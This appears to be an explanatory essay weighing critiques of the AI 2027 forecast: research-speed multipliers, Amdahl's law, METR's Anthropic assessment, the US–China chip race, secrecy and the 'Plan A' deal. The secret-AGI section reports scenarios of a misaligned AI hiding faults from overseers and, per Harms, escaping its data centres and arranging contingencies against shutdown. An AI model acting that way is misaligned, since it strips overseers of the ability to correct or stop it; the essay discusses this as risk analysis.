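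A researcher who thinks 30 times faster has a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers' median guess was that they would work 60% as fast with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because work at the leading companies needs more computing power, and extended it to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% gives an overall speedup of about 7 times, though their formula gives 26%, which makes it nearly 8. With the poll's 60% instead of 40%, the speedup would have been 14 times.

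They then multiplied the 7 by 3 to account for having 30 times as many workers, and by 2.5 to account for every worker being as good as the best. The 2.5 comes from eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Finally, they roughly halved the result to 26 because copies of one AI share blind spots.

As a check, they used a survey of five current and former employees of leading AI companies. The survey asked how much faster AI would improve if everyone at the company had 30 copies working 30 times as fast. The answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average to isolate software progress, multiplied by the same factor of 2.5 for quality, and got a 24-fold speedup. They were surprised at how well the two methods agreed, though using the same quality factor in both made agreement more likely.

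A third method, which multiplies together the speedups from all the ways AI could save time, gave a multiplier of 417. The AI Futures Project rejected that as too high, but kept the multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder, which came from a shorter version of the same method.

The multipliers above 25 depend on research taste, or skill at choosing experiments. The eight friends thought a company where everyone had the best researcher's taste would progress 3.25 times as fast as one where everyone had the median researcher's. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that two more steps of this size are possible above the best human, which would multiply progress by about 10 and raise the multiplier from 25 to 250. They then applied a further factor of 8, which they called a rough estimate, to reach 2,000. They saw no sign that returns to taste flatten out at the top of the human range, but nobody has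 measured what happens beyond it.

### Amdahl's law

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If AI can't shorten one day of a ten-day project, the project still takes a day even if AI does the rest instantly, so the speed-up is at most tenfold. For a speed-up of 2,000, only about one hour of a working year's work could still be done at ordinary human speed.

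Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, centred his critique on Amdahl's Law. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (Newman, 2025) lists some of the many jobs involved in building a new model besides running experiments, such as cleaning data, designing tests and checking safety. Some of these would surely be harder to automate than others. In Newman's experience, the law often starts to limit progress at speed-ups as small as twofold, and he described a forecast of a 2,000-fold speed-up as "pricing to perfection".

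Kokotajlo and Lifland had already argued that the pace of progress can more than double even if AI can't run experiments any faster, as long as it chooses much better ones. Newman replied that this argument works if progress is the product of two factors, but that AI research consists of many different activities, and better choices in one won't make up for delays in all the others.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gave a better answer in the comments. He pointed out that a superhuman AI researcher is by definition better than the best humans at the whole job, so no tasks are left that only humans can do. Even on tasks where AI is only as good as a person and extra copies don't help, it works 30 times as fast. In the ten-day project, the one day of work that limited the speedup would take less than an hour, and the maximum speedup would rise from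 10 times to 300 times.

In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman accepted this and withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But he noted that such broad definitions make the milestones harder to reach, so his objection now applies to the time needed to reach them. Greenblatt thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably have to rival the best human experts at basically everything except vision. If getting there from a superhuman coder took 20 years of unaided human work instead of about four, the step would take two years rather than four months under the forecast's own multipliers.

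The definitions also cover only mental work, and faster thinking would not speed up physical repairs. Another commenter on Newman's post described how chips, cables and power supplies fail during large training runs and technicians have to replace them.

Greenblatt conceded that a shortage of computing power could be very important, and said any good argument for bottlenecks would have to be about that shortage. He thought better research taste and perfect execution might make each experiment more than 100 times as useful, though he admitted this looked aggressive. The AI Futures Project endorsed his reply. But in the same thread he said the forecast's multipliers were too high and its estimates of how long humans alone would take were somewhat too long. On balance, he expected a somewhat slower takeoff than the forecast did, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

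### Three imaginary companies

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approached the question of computing power by imagining three companies. All three use the same total amount of it, which the table gives in years of work by an H100, a common Nvidia chip:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
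| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median for a leading AI company | Typical of a leading company that has hired quickly | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times faster than people, so each calendar year gives them 50 years of working time.

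SlowCorp would presumably get much less done than NormalCorp. Greenblatt, who did most of the writing, guessed that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's output. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is a similar change in the other direction, with a much larger increase in staff, so it should speed up progress at least 10 times, and his best guess was 20. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be far less productive than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp hardly more productive, has to explain why extra labour stops helping at exactly the pace of human researchers. Aliens who think 50 times slower than humans could wrongly claim that it stops helping at their own pace.

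Greenblatt's figure of 20 is close to the 25 in *Takeoff Forecast*, but he took the number and speed of his AI researchers more or less from AI 2027 (he said his own estimates were similar). He also drew a more modest conclusion, that a speed-up above 20 should bring at least three years' worth of overall AI progress in the first year.

Adding labour may not mirror taking it away, for several reasons. One is that large teams waste effort. Greenblatt and Lifland allowed for this by cutting SlowCorp's staff only fivefold while raising AutomatedCorp's 50-fold. They treated the two changes as equally important, since 5 to the power 0.7 and 50 to the power 0.3 are both about 3. A commenter still thought a 10-fold speed-up was more likely than a 20-fold one, because a thousand research groups might make the same 20 discoveries 50 times over. Greenblatt answered that even under a harsh penalty,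 50 times the staff would be worth a fivefold gain in speed, and that the AIs are already 50 times faster. So this objection might halve the estimate, but it leaves a large speed-up.

The balance between labour and computing power is more of a problem. AI companies choose how to split their money between staff and chips, so they may already be near the point where losing researchers would slow progress a lot and adding more would speed it up only a little. Similarly, a farm with a hundredth of the water grows much less wheat, but one with a hundred times the water doesn't grow much more. Greenblatt and Lifland doubted that companies were near that point, because the computing power available for AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold in the previous 12 years without either input becoming a hard limit.

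A commenter on the forum copy of *Slow corporations* replied that the field had years to adapt to that growth. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher but only a week to use them, which is too short for an ordinary training run. It would struggle because its methods were designed for different conditions. A SlowCorp that had always had few researchers and plenty of chips would have developed suitable methods and do much better, though the commenter couldn't guess how much. This weakens the argument considerably, because the figure of 10 comes from an intuition about how badly SlowCorp would do, and part of that intuition reflects a handicap with no matching advantage for AutomatedCorp.

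Another commenter thought research was limited by the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. That number didn't grow ten-million-fold, because the largest models grew too. Small experiments may not be able to replace these large ones. Researchers could hardly have invented today's reasoning models by experimenting on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, if it was too weak to learn to reason at all.

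Greenblatt suggested the AIs could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments near that size. He estimated this would sacrifice a bit over four years of algorithmic progress, which the AIs would make up in under three months at 20 times the normal speed. The commenter agreed that the strategy was plausible. But the AIs only reach that speed if the smaller models are still big enough to learn from, and the two disagreed about whether they would be.

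### Customers, investors and the public

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expected progress to slow for reasons outside the laboratory. He argued that as AI becomes more important, nimble startups turn into cumbersome corporate suppliers that spend more of their computing power on customers, leaving less for research. He also expected the public to turn against them.

The AI Futures Project agreed that these effects were real, but in its scenario most of the development happens in private, before society has adopted AI much more widely than it had in 2025. Leicht had anticipated this reply, arguing that companies have to deploy AI quickly and successfully to justify ever larger investments, and that governments need the same reassurance to keep supporting them. The team answered that the intelligence explosion would take only about a year, and that private demonstrations would keep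 investors paying for that long. It pointed to Safe Superintelligence, a startup worth $30 billion that had never made a product.

Investors probably would pay for a year. But the reply assumes that the explosion would be short, which is the point in dispute. If the same progress took five years, Leicht's brakes would have time to work. The reply also doesn't address the years before the explosion, when companies have to raise the money for the chips. Those years have gone better than Leicht feared, and the leading companies' revenue has overtaken the scenario's figures, but they earned that revenue by deploying their products.

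### Evidence from Anthropic

The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), largely because it had come to expect AI to speed up research less before AI could do all the coding. Evidence from Anthropic now suggests that the project lowered its estimate of this speedup too much.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They found no obvious bottleneck to progress accelerating further over the next year, which gives some support to the forecast's fourth premise.

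The doubling is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, as Lorica noted. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the rest of the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

But Anthropic's own figures were similar. In August it had reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of that report put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

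The forecast's progress multipliers count only software, so a multiplier of 2 is different from a doubling of overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated that such a doubling would require software to improve two to three times as fast. She then assumed that researchers and computing power matter equally, so that software progress rises with the square root of research labour. Researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast, or perhaps ten times, since ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

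That places Anthropic below 5, the forecast's lowest multiplier, which it assigns to the superhuman coder. Cotra's rule also gives some support to the forecast's treatment of computing power. Under the rule, making researchers 30 times as fast would speed up software progress 5.5 times, not far from Kokotajlo and Lifland's 7. But a multiplier of 250 would require research labour worth 62,500 times today's unaided human effort, and no observation at Anthropic comes close to testing that.

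In September 2026, Anthropic also estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the research went. If Claude did its 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to 1.35 times.

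There is also a little evidence on research taste, which matters more for the later multipliers. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A multiplier of 250 would require Claude's choices to be worth about ten times as much as those of the best researcher in the company.

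## China, secrecy and what readers were told to do

*Takeoff Forecast* treats the supply of chips as the main limit on AI research, and the AI Futures Project used the same idea to explain why China never catches up in the scenario. Many readers doubted this because China has excellent researchers and plenty of electricity, and its company DeepSeek had just startled the industry with R1, a cheap reasoning model. The team replied in late April 2025 with *Why America Wins*, which puts China three to six months behind through 2028.

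### From chips to months

The team estimated that America had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and it expected these shares to hold until 2027. The best chips come from TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that depends on American and allied equipment. Since 2022 the American government has barred TSMC from selling them to China, though many still got there through smuggling and loopholes. The team tentatively estimated that the controls made computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which were also spending about a quarter as much on chips as American companies.

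The number of chips a single project can use matters more than a country's total. America had five times as many chips as China, but they were spread across several companies. Google had about 15% of the world's total, OpenAI had 5–10% and China's DeepSeek had barely 1%. In the scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 and gets 10% of the world's total into one national project, while the leading American company grows to 15–20%. That gives the American company only 1.5 to 2 times as much computing power as the Chinese project.

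The team didn't explain how this becomes a lead of three to six months, but the growth rate it used gives almost exactly that. If the computing power behind the largest AI systems grows fourfold a year, a project behind by a factor of 1.5 needs three and a half months to reach the leader's current position, and one behind by a factor of 2 needs six months.

The team called its assumptions conservative, partly because it assumed China would centralise "almost all" of its chips. But its figures have China centralising 10 out of 15, which is only two-thirds. If China pooled everything, it would match the low end of the American range and the lead could disappear.

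Chip share also predicts the lag badly for existing companies. DeepSeek had between a fifth and a tenth of OpenAI's share, which should have put it 14 to 20 months behind, but Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that R1 came out only 130 days after the first proprietary model that scored as well.

The team's partial explanation was that algorithmic secrets leak, because companies learn from each other's products and papers and hire each other's researchers. The team used this to argue that China's talent wouldn't give it an edge, but leaks help whoever is behind, and that was China. It also argued that extra researchers achieve little when chips are scarce. *Takeoff Forecast* assumes that a thousandfold increase in research labour makes progress only 25 times as fast, so the team thought that having two to four times America's talent would make little difference.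 This understates the effect, because the same forecast assumes that 30 times as many workers triple the pace. By that rule, two to four times as many would raise it by roughly 25–55%, which is less than America's advantage in chips but in the same range.

The answers on chips and energy were stronger. Huawei could design good chips but relied on wafers from TSMC, and its domestic supplier, SMIC, lacked the extreme ultraviolet machines that only the Dutch company ASML has built. The team thought China might make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if America kept enforcing its export controls badly, and in the late 2030s if it enforced them well. China's energy advantage mattered less because extra electricity is no use without chips to power.

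Both answers depend on the intelligence explosion coming soon. The team admitted that China would be in a strong position if it came in the 2030s. That concession was more awkward in late 2025, when the team had moved its forecast dates later, than it is now.

The team said it would be happiest if the United States and China stopped racing and agreed on an international framework for AI. For readers who cared more about winning, it recommended enforcing the chip controls. It thought enforcement could turn a slight US lead that vanishes by 2030 into a strong one that lasts to 2035 and beyond. The agency in charge had a budget of only $200 million, and one think tank had estimated that better enforcement would cost $57 million. The two positions are compatible, since a country that expects to lose a race has more reason to agree to stop it. But the team also wrote that enforcement could decide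 between "total American domination of the future" and total Chinese domination, wording that could put off a negotiating partner.

### Harms's objections and the evidence from 2026

Max Harms shared the team's view of the danger but disagreed about the race. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, he objected to the scenario's single American leader, three or more months ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had once been the clear front-runner but no longer was. He expected job moves by researchers, published results and gossip to keep the leading companies within about two months of each other.

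He also doubted that China was falling behind, or that the Chinese thought they were. He said they were happy to be fast followers, and would steal algorithms but wouldn't waste spies on stealing a finished model. If China centralised while the American companies kept competing, he wouldn't be surprised if it were level or even ahead by August 2027, with better algorithms making up for fewer chips. He also thought President Trump was far too unpredictable for the White House to be as orderly as it is in the scenario.

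The AI Futures Project replied that most industries have a leader, and that in an intelligence explosion even a short lead becomes a wide gap in ability. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the lead will be three months rather than three weeks. The team also argued that the Trump administration could take good advice, because it had just stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market.

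Harms was right about the unpredictability, but that example did not hold up. The administration later let Nvidia resume sales. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, the commerce secretary explained that China had required this before it would ship materials that American supply chains needed. The argument then moved to the much stronger H200. The Council on Foreign Relations warned in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also applied export controls to an American company, Anthropic, which had to suspend two new models three days after releasing them. The department lifted those controls on 30 June.

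He was also right about the close American rivals. The programmer Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that in October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the same score, 53. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model made by Moonshot, scored 55, behind only another Anthropic model, which scored 58.

By 3 December, after further American releases, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best public proprietary models on a different index, a gap at the short end of the team's range. The comparison is rough because he measured one company's released product, while the scenario compares a national project with an unreleased model. American companies may have reached Kimi's score privately some time before they released anything that good.

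The evidence on hardware favours the team. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted cooling units in satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia to work out how much power its buildings could use, then estimated which chips filled them. They put the site's computing capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, yet it has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

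*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will also produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Somala and Bye think Huawei will stay about four years behind until 2030, and that China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines before then. Comparing the two companies overstates the gap between the countries, because Chinese companies also use foreign chips. But the forecast fits the team's view that electricity wouldn't let China catch up in time, despite the vast expansion of power generation that Yew and Wen (2026) describe in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*.

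China's AI models are close to America's, but it is far behind in chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted this combination in the same month that *Why America Wins* came out. The team argued that chips will decide the race, but that depends on what happens once AIs do the research. A company could then use its chips to run more AI researchers, and its secrets might leak more slowly.

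### The case against secret AGI

Kokotajlo thought leaks would be much less likely once a company had AGI. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guessed that the public already heard about a new ability three to nine months after it first existed inside a company. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen this delay because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down. They would also find secrecy easier, since a project whose AIs do the research needs fewer people.

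So only a few dozen people would be checking whether the newest AIs could be trusted. An equally small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to ignore. Kokotajlo expected even power-hungry executives to tell the president about the project, because a president who learned of it from a whistleblower might stop it, while one who already knew would see the whistleblower as a traitor.

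He next distinguished two kinds of mistake such a group could make in training. Some leave an AI that doesn't mind being corrected. Others leave one that tries to stop people from noticing the problem, and a single mistake of this kind could be catastrophic in a system that is smarter than its overseers and has wide access. He thought hurried, largely automated development would produce at least a few, and that the most likely result was a misaligned AI that the people in charge believed was safe. He gave rough odds for the different kinds of misalignment in a footnote, but they add up to 95% and include two categories he never defined, so they don't help much.

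If the AI did turn out to be loyal, the same few people would have unprecedented power, which they could use to take over the government. Kokotajlo also worried about milder temptations. For example, executives who had been reckless might ask their AIs how to avoid being tried for it.

The premise about secrecy is the weakest. Harms expected companies to keep releasing models because they need to attract staff and investors, and because people in Silicon Valley love to talk about their successes. The record since then is mixed. Anthropic let METR assess its research, which was more open than Kokotajlo expected by default, but the heavy redactions fit his prediction.

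Harms also made the danger inside the company look worse. Wei Dai had asked why Agent-4 doesn't resist when caught, and part of Kokotajlo's answer was that escaping would be very risky. Harms thought leaving the government with an off switch was risky too. He pointed out that Agent-4 will have read AI 2027, so it will know how the slowdown ending goes. He expected it to break out of its data centres as a precaution and set up contingencies that would trigger if anyone shut it down. If he is right, a small team that discovers the problem late may never get to act on it, which is a good reason to let outsiders look earlier.

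Kokotajlo had once opposed openness because he thought that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, and that the best protection against bad people with AGI was for good people to get there first. He changed his mind because he now thought rivals would race as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out regardless. Stalin had learned about the atomic bomb even though the Manhattan Project hid it from Congress. Kokotajlo had also come to think that even good people would be tempted to abuse this much power.

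He didn't want companies to publish the models themselves, which terrorists could then use. His proposals were that:

- chief executives promise never to train AGI in secret;
- companies that reach a set score on certain tests publish their best internal results from then on;
- at least 10,000 outside researchers get monitored access to every model a company is still using internally;
- companies publish a safety case, meaning a written argument that their AI won't cause catastrophic harm, and let employees criticise it publicly without asking permission.

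He thought this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the safety problem, though the same few people would still make the decisions. It also fits *Why America Wins* better than it first appears, because publishing test scores and safety arguments doesn't erase a lead that comes from chips.

A reader objected that American companies don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so disclosure would show domestic rivals which research directions work and help them raise money. The reader also said that access to the models would let rivals train their own models on the answers. Another reader replied that investors and people in the industry mostly know what is going on already, and that what matters is whether a company with a bigger lead would really spend more of it on safety. The first reader was sympathetic but added that the most careful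 companies might have the most to lose, since they probably guard their secrets best. Kokotajlo's point about Chinese spies doesn't address the concern about domestic rivals. Publishing scores and safety cases reveals far less than opening the models to 10,000 people, so the objection applies mainly to the access proposal.

### Hidden prompts and confusing names

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions with rants about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed a rogue employee and published Grok's system prompt, the hidden instructions a chatbot receives before the user types anything. The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* urged other companies to do the same. It also asked them to publish their model specs, the longer documents that set out the values a company tries to train into its AI, because a patient manipulator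 would alter the AI's training rather than its prompt. Companies could black out dangerous passages, such as bomb-making details, and whistleblower protection laws would deter them from publishing a fake spec. The team wanted specs made public because a company might one day use one to tell a superintelligence to obey the chief executive even when the orders are unethical.

Two months later, Grok was producing antisemitic posts. xAI blamed instructions missing from its published prompts, as Willison (2026) noted, so voluntary disclosure had failed almost at once. In April 2026 he wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI company publishing the prompts for its chat products.

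In a lighter exercise, the AI Futures Project wrote a guide to OpenAI's model names, using prices and the date at which each model's knowledge stops to guess which models OpenAI had built from which. Its leading guess was that GPT-5 would be the very large GPT-4.5, or a new model of similar size, with added reasoning training, at a cost of about $2 billion in computing power. This looks wrong by the team's own method, because when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI charged developers $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, the same as for the much smaller GPT-4o, compared with $150 for GPT-4.5. Price is only a rough guide to size, though. The team conceded that none of this really mattered, but it objected to the habit of secrecy, which proves deadly in its scenario.

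### Advice to readers

In the AI Futures Project's 28 June post, *What you can do about AI 2027*, Lifland told readers to "act with urgency but not certainty". He wrote that humanity might have only two years left, but that AGI could easily take longer, so people who couldn't help yet should prepare to help later. He also asked readers not to take extreme, uncooperative actions or do anything that seems very bad by common-sense ethics.

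He then described a world that was ready for an intelligence explosion. Governments have spent tens of billions preparing, and officials regularly interview the companies' top researchers. Companies report how much AI is speeding up their work. Their safety cases have to show either that their AIs aren't working against them or that the AIs couldn't do catastrophic damage if they were, and a company stops if its case is too weak. America and China use inspectors and checks built into the chips to enforce a deal. The system logs everything the president or a chief executive asks the most powerful AIs, so that neither can use them to seize power. A reader pointed out that a president could borrow someone else's account, so the monitoring would have to cover everyone.

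Lifland pointed people looking for work to policy, technical safety research, journalism, information security and AI tools that help people make decisions or cooperate, and to fellowships for getting started. He said everyone else could join the public discussion, talk to friends and family, or give money. He included his own organisation among the places to work or donate.

A volunteer for PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, complained that Lifland had left out activism. The volunteer had lobbied officials and held a protest while keeping an unrelated job, and a representative's office had confirmed that the repeated calls and emails made a difference. Lifland had written that organised advocacy "may also play an important role", but he gave no advice on how to do it. When another reader in the AI Futures Project thread said that activism over the past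 20 years had been at least as likely to do harm as good, the volunteer answered that people worried about AI had erred almost entirely on the side of caution. Lifland wanted governments to act within two years, so one sentence on public pressure seems thin.

### Plan A

Lifland had promised that the team's next project would include detailed recommendations for governments and companies. The AI Futures Project published them in July 2026 as *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". Like *AI 2027*, it is a year-by-year scenario, but it describes what the team thinks should happen. In it, America and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

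Alexander explained how the plan works in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them all into data centres that each side can inspect. AI companies keep working under a shared limit on AI ability, which the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and set those AIs to work on alignment, inside data centres built to contain them even if they are hostile. The team calculated that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to become a decisive threat.

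Plan A goes well beyond the openness Kokotajlo asked for in 2025. He now wants companies to publish almost everything about how they train their models, he told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He also wants both countries to destroy any data centres built after the deal if it collapses, because otherwise they would resume the race with 10 or even 100 times the computing power. His shorter-term wish list includes making companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research.

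In the same interview, the team gave 5–20% odds of something like Plan A happening, and Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it did. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, quoted slightly lower odds of 3–15%, and the team's estimate that the agreement had a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. He objected that a plan can't simply assume the political change it depends on. Alexander had acknowledged that America is wise in this story because the team wrote it that way, while China behaves as it really might. Alexander thought China would agree because it is losing and would welcome an enforced tie. The evidence on chips supports his view that China is losing, though Kimi's scores give China some reason to think otherwise.

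Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress mostly follows American progress, so it would slow down too. The short lags that Raschka measured are consistent with this, but they also suggest that Chinese companies would catch up with a paused American industry within months. Nobody knows how fast they would progress after that, without American advances to follow.
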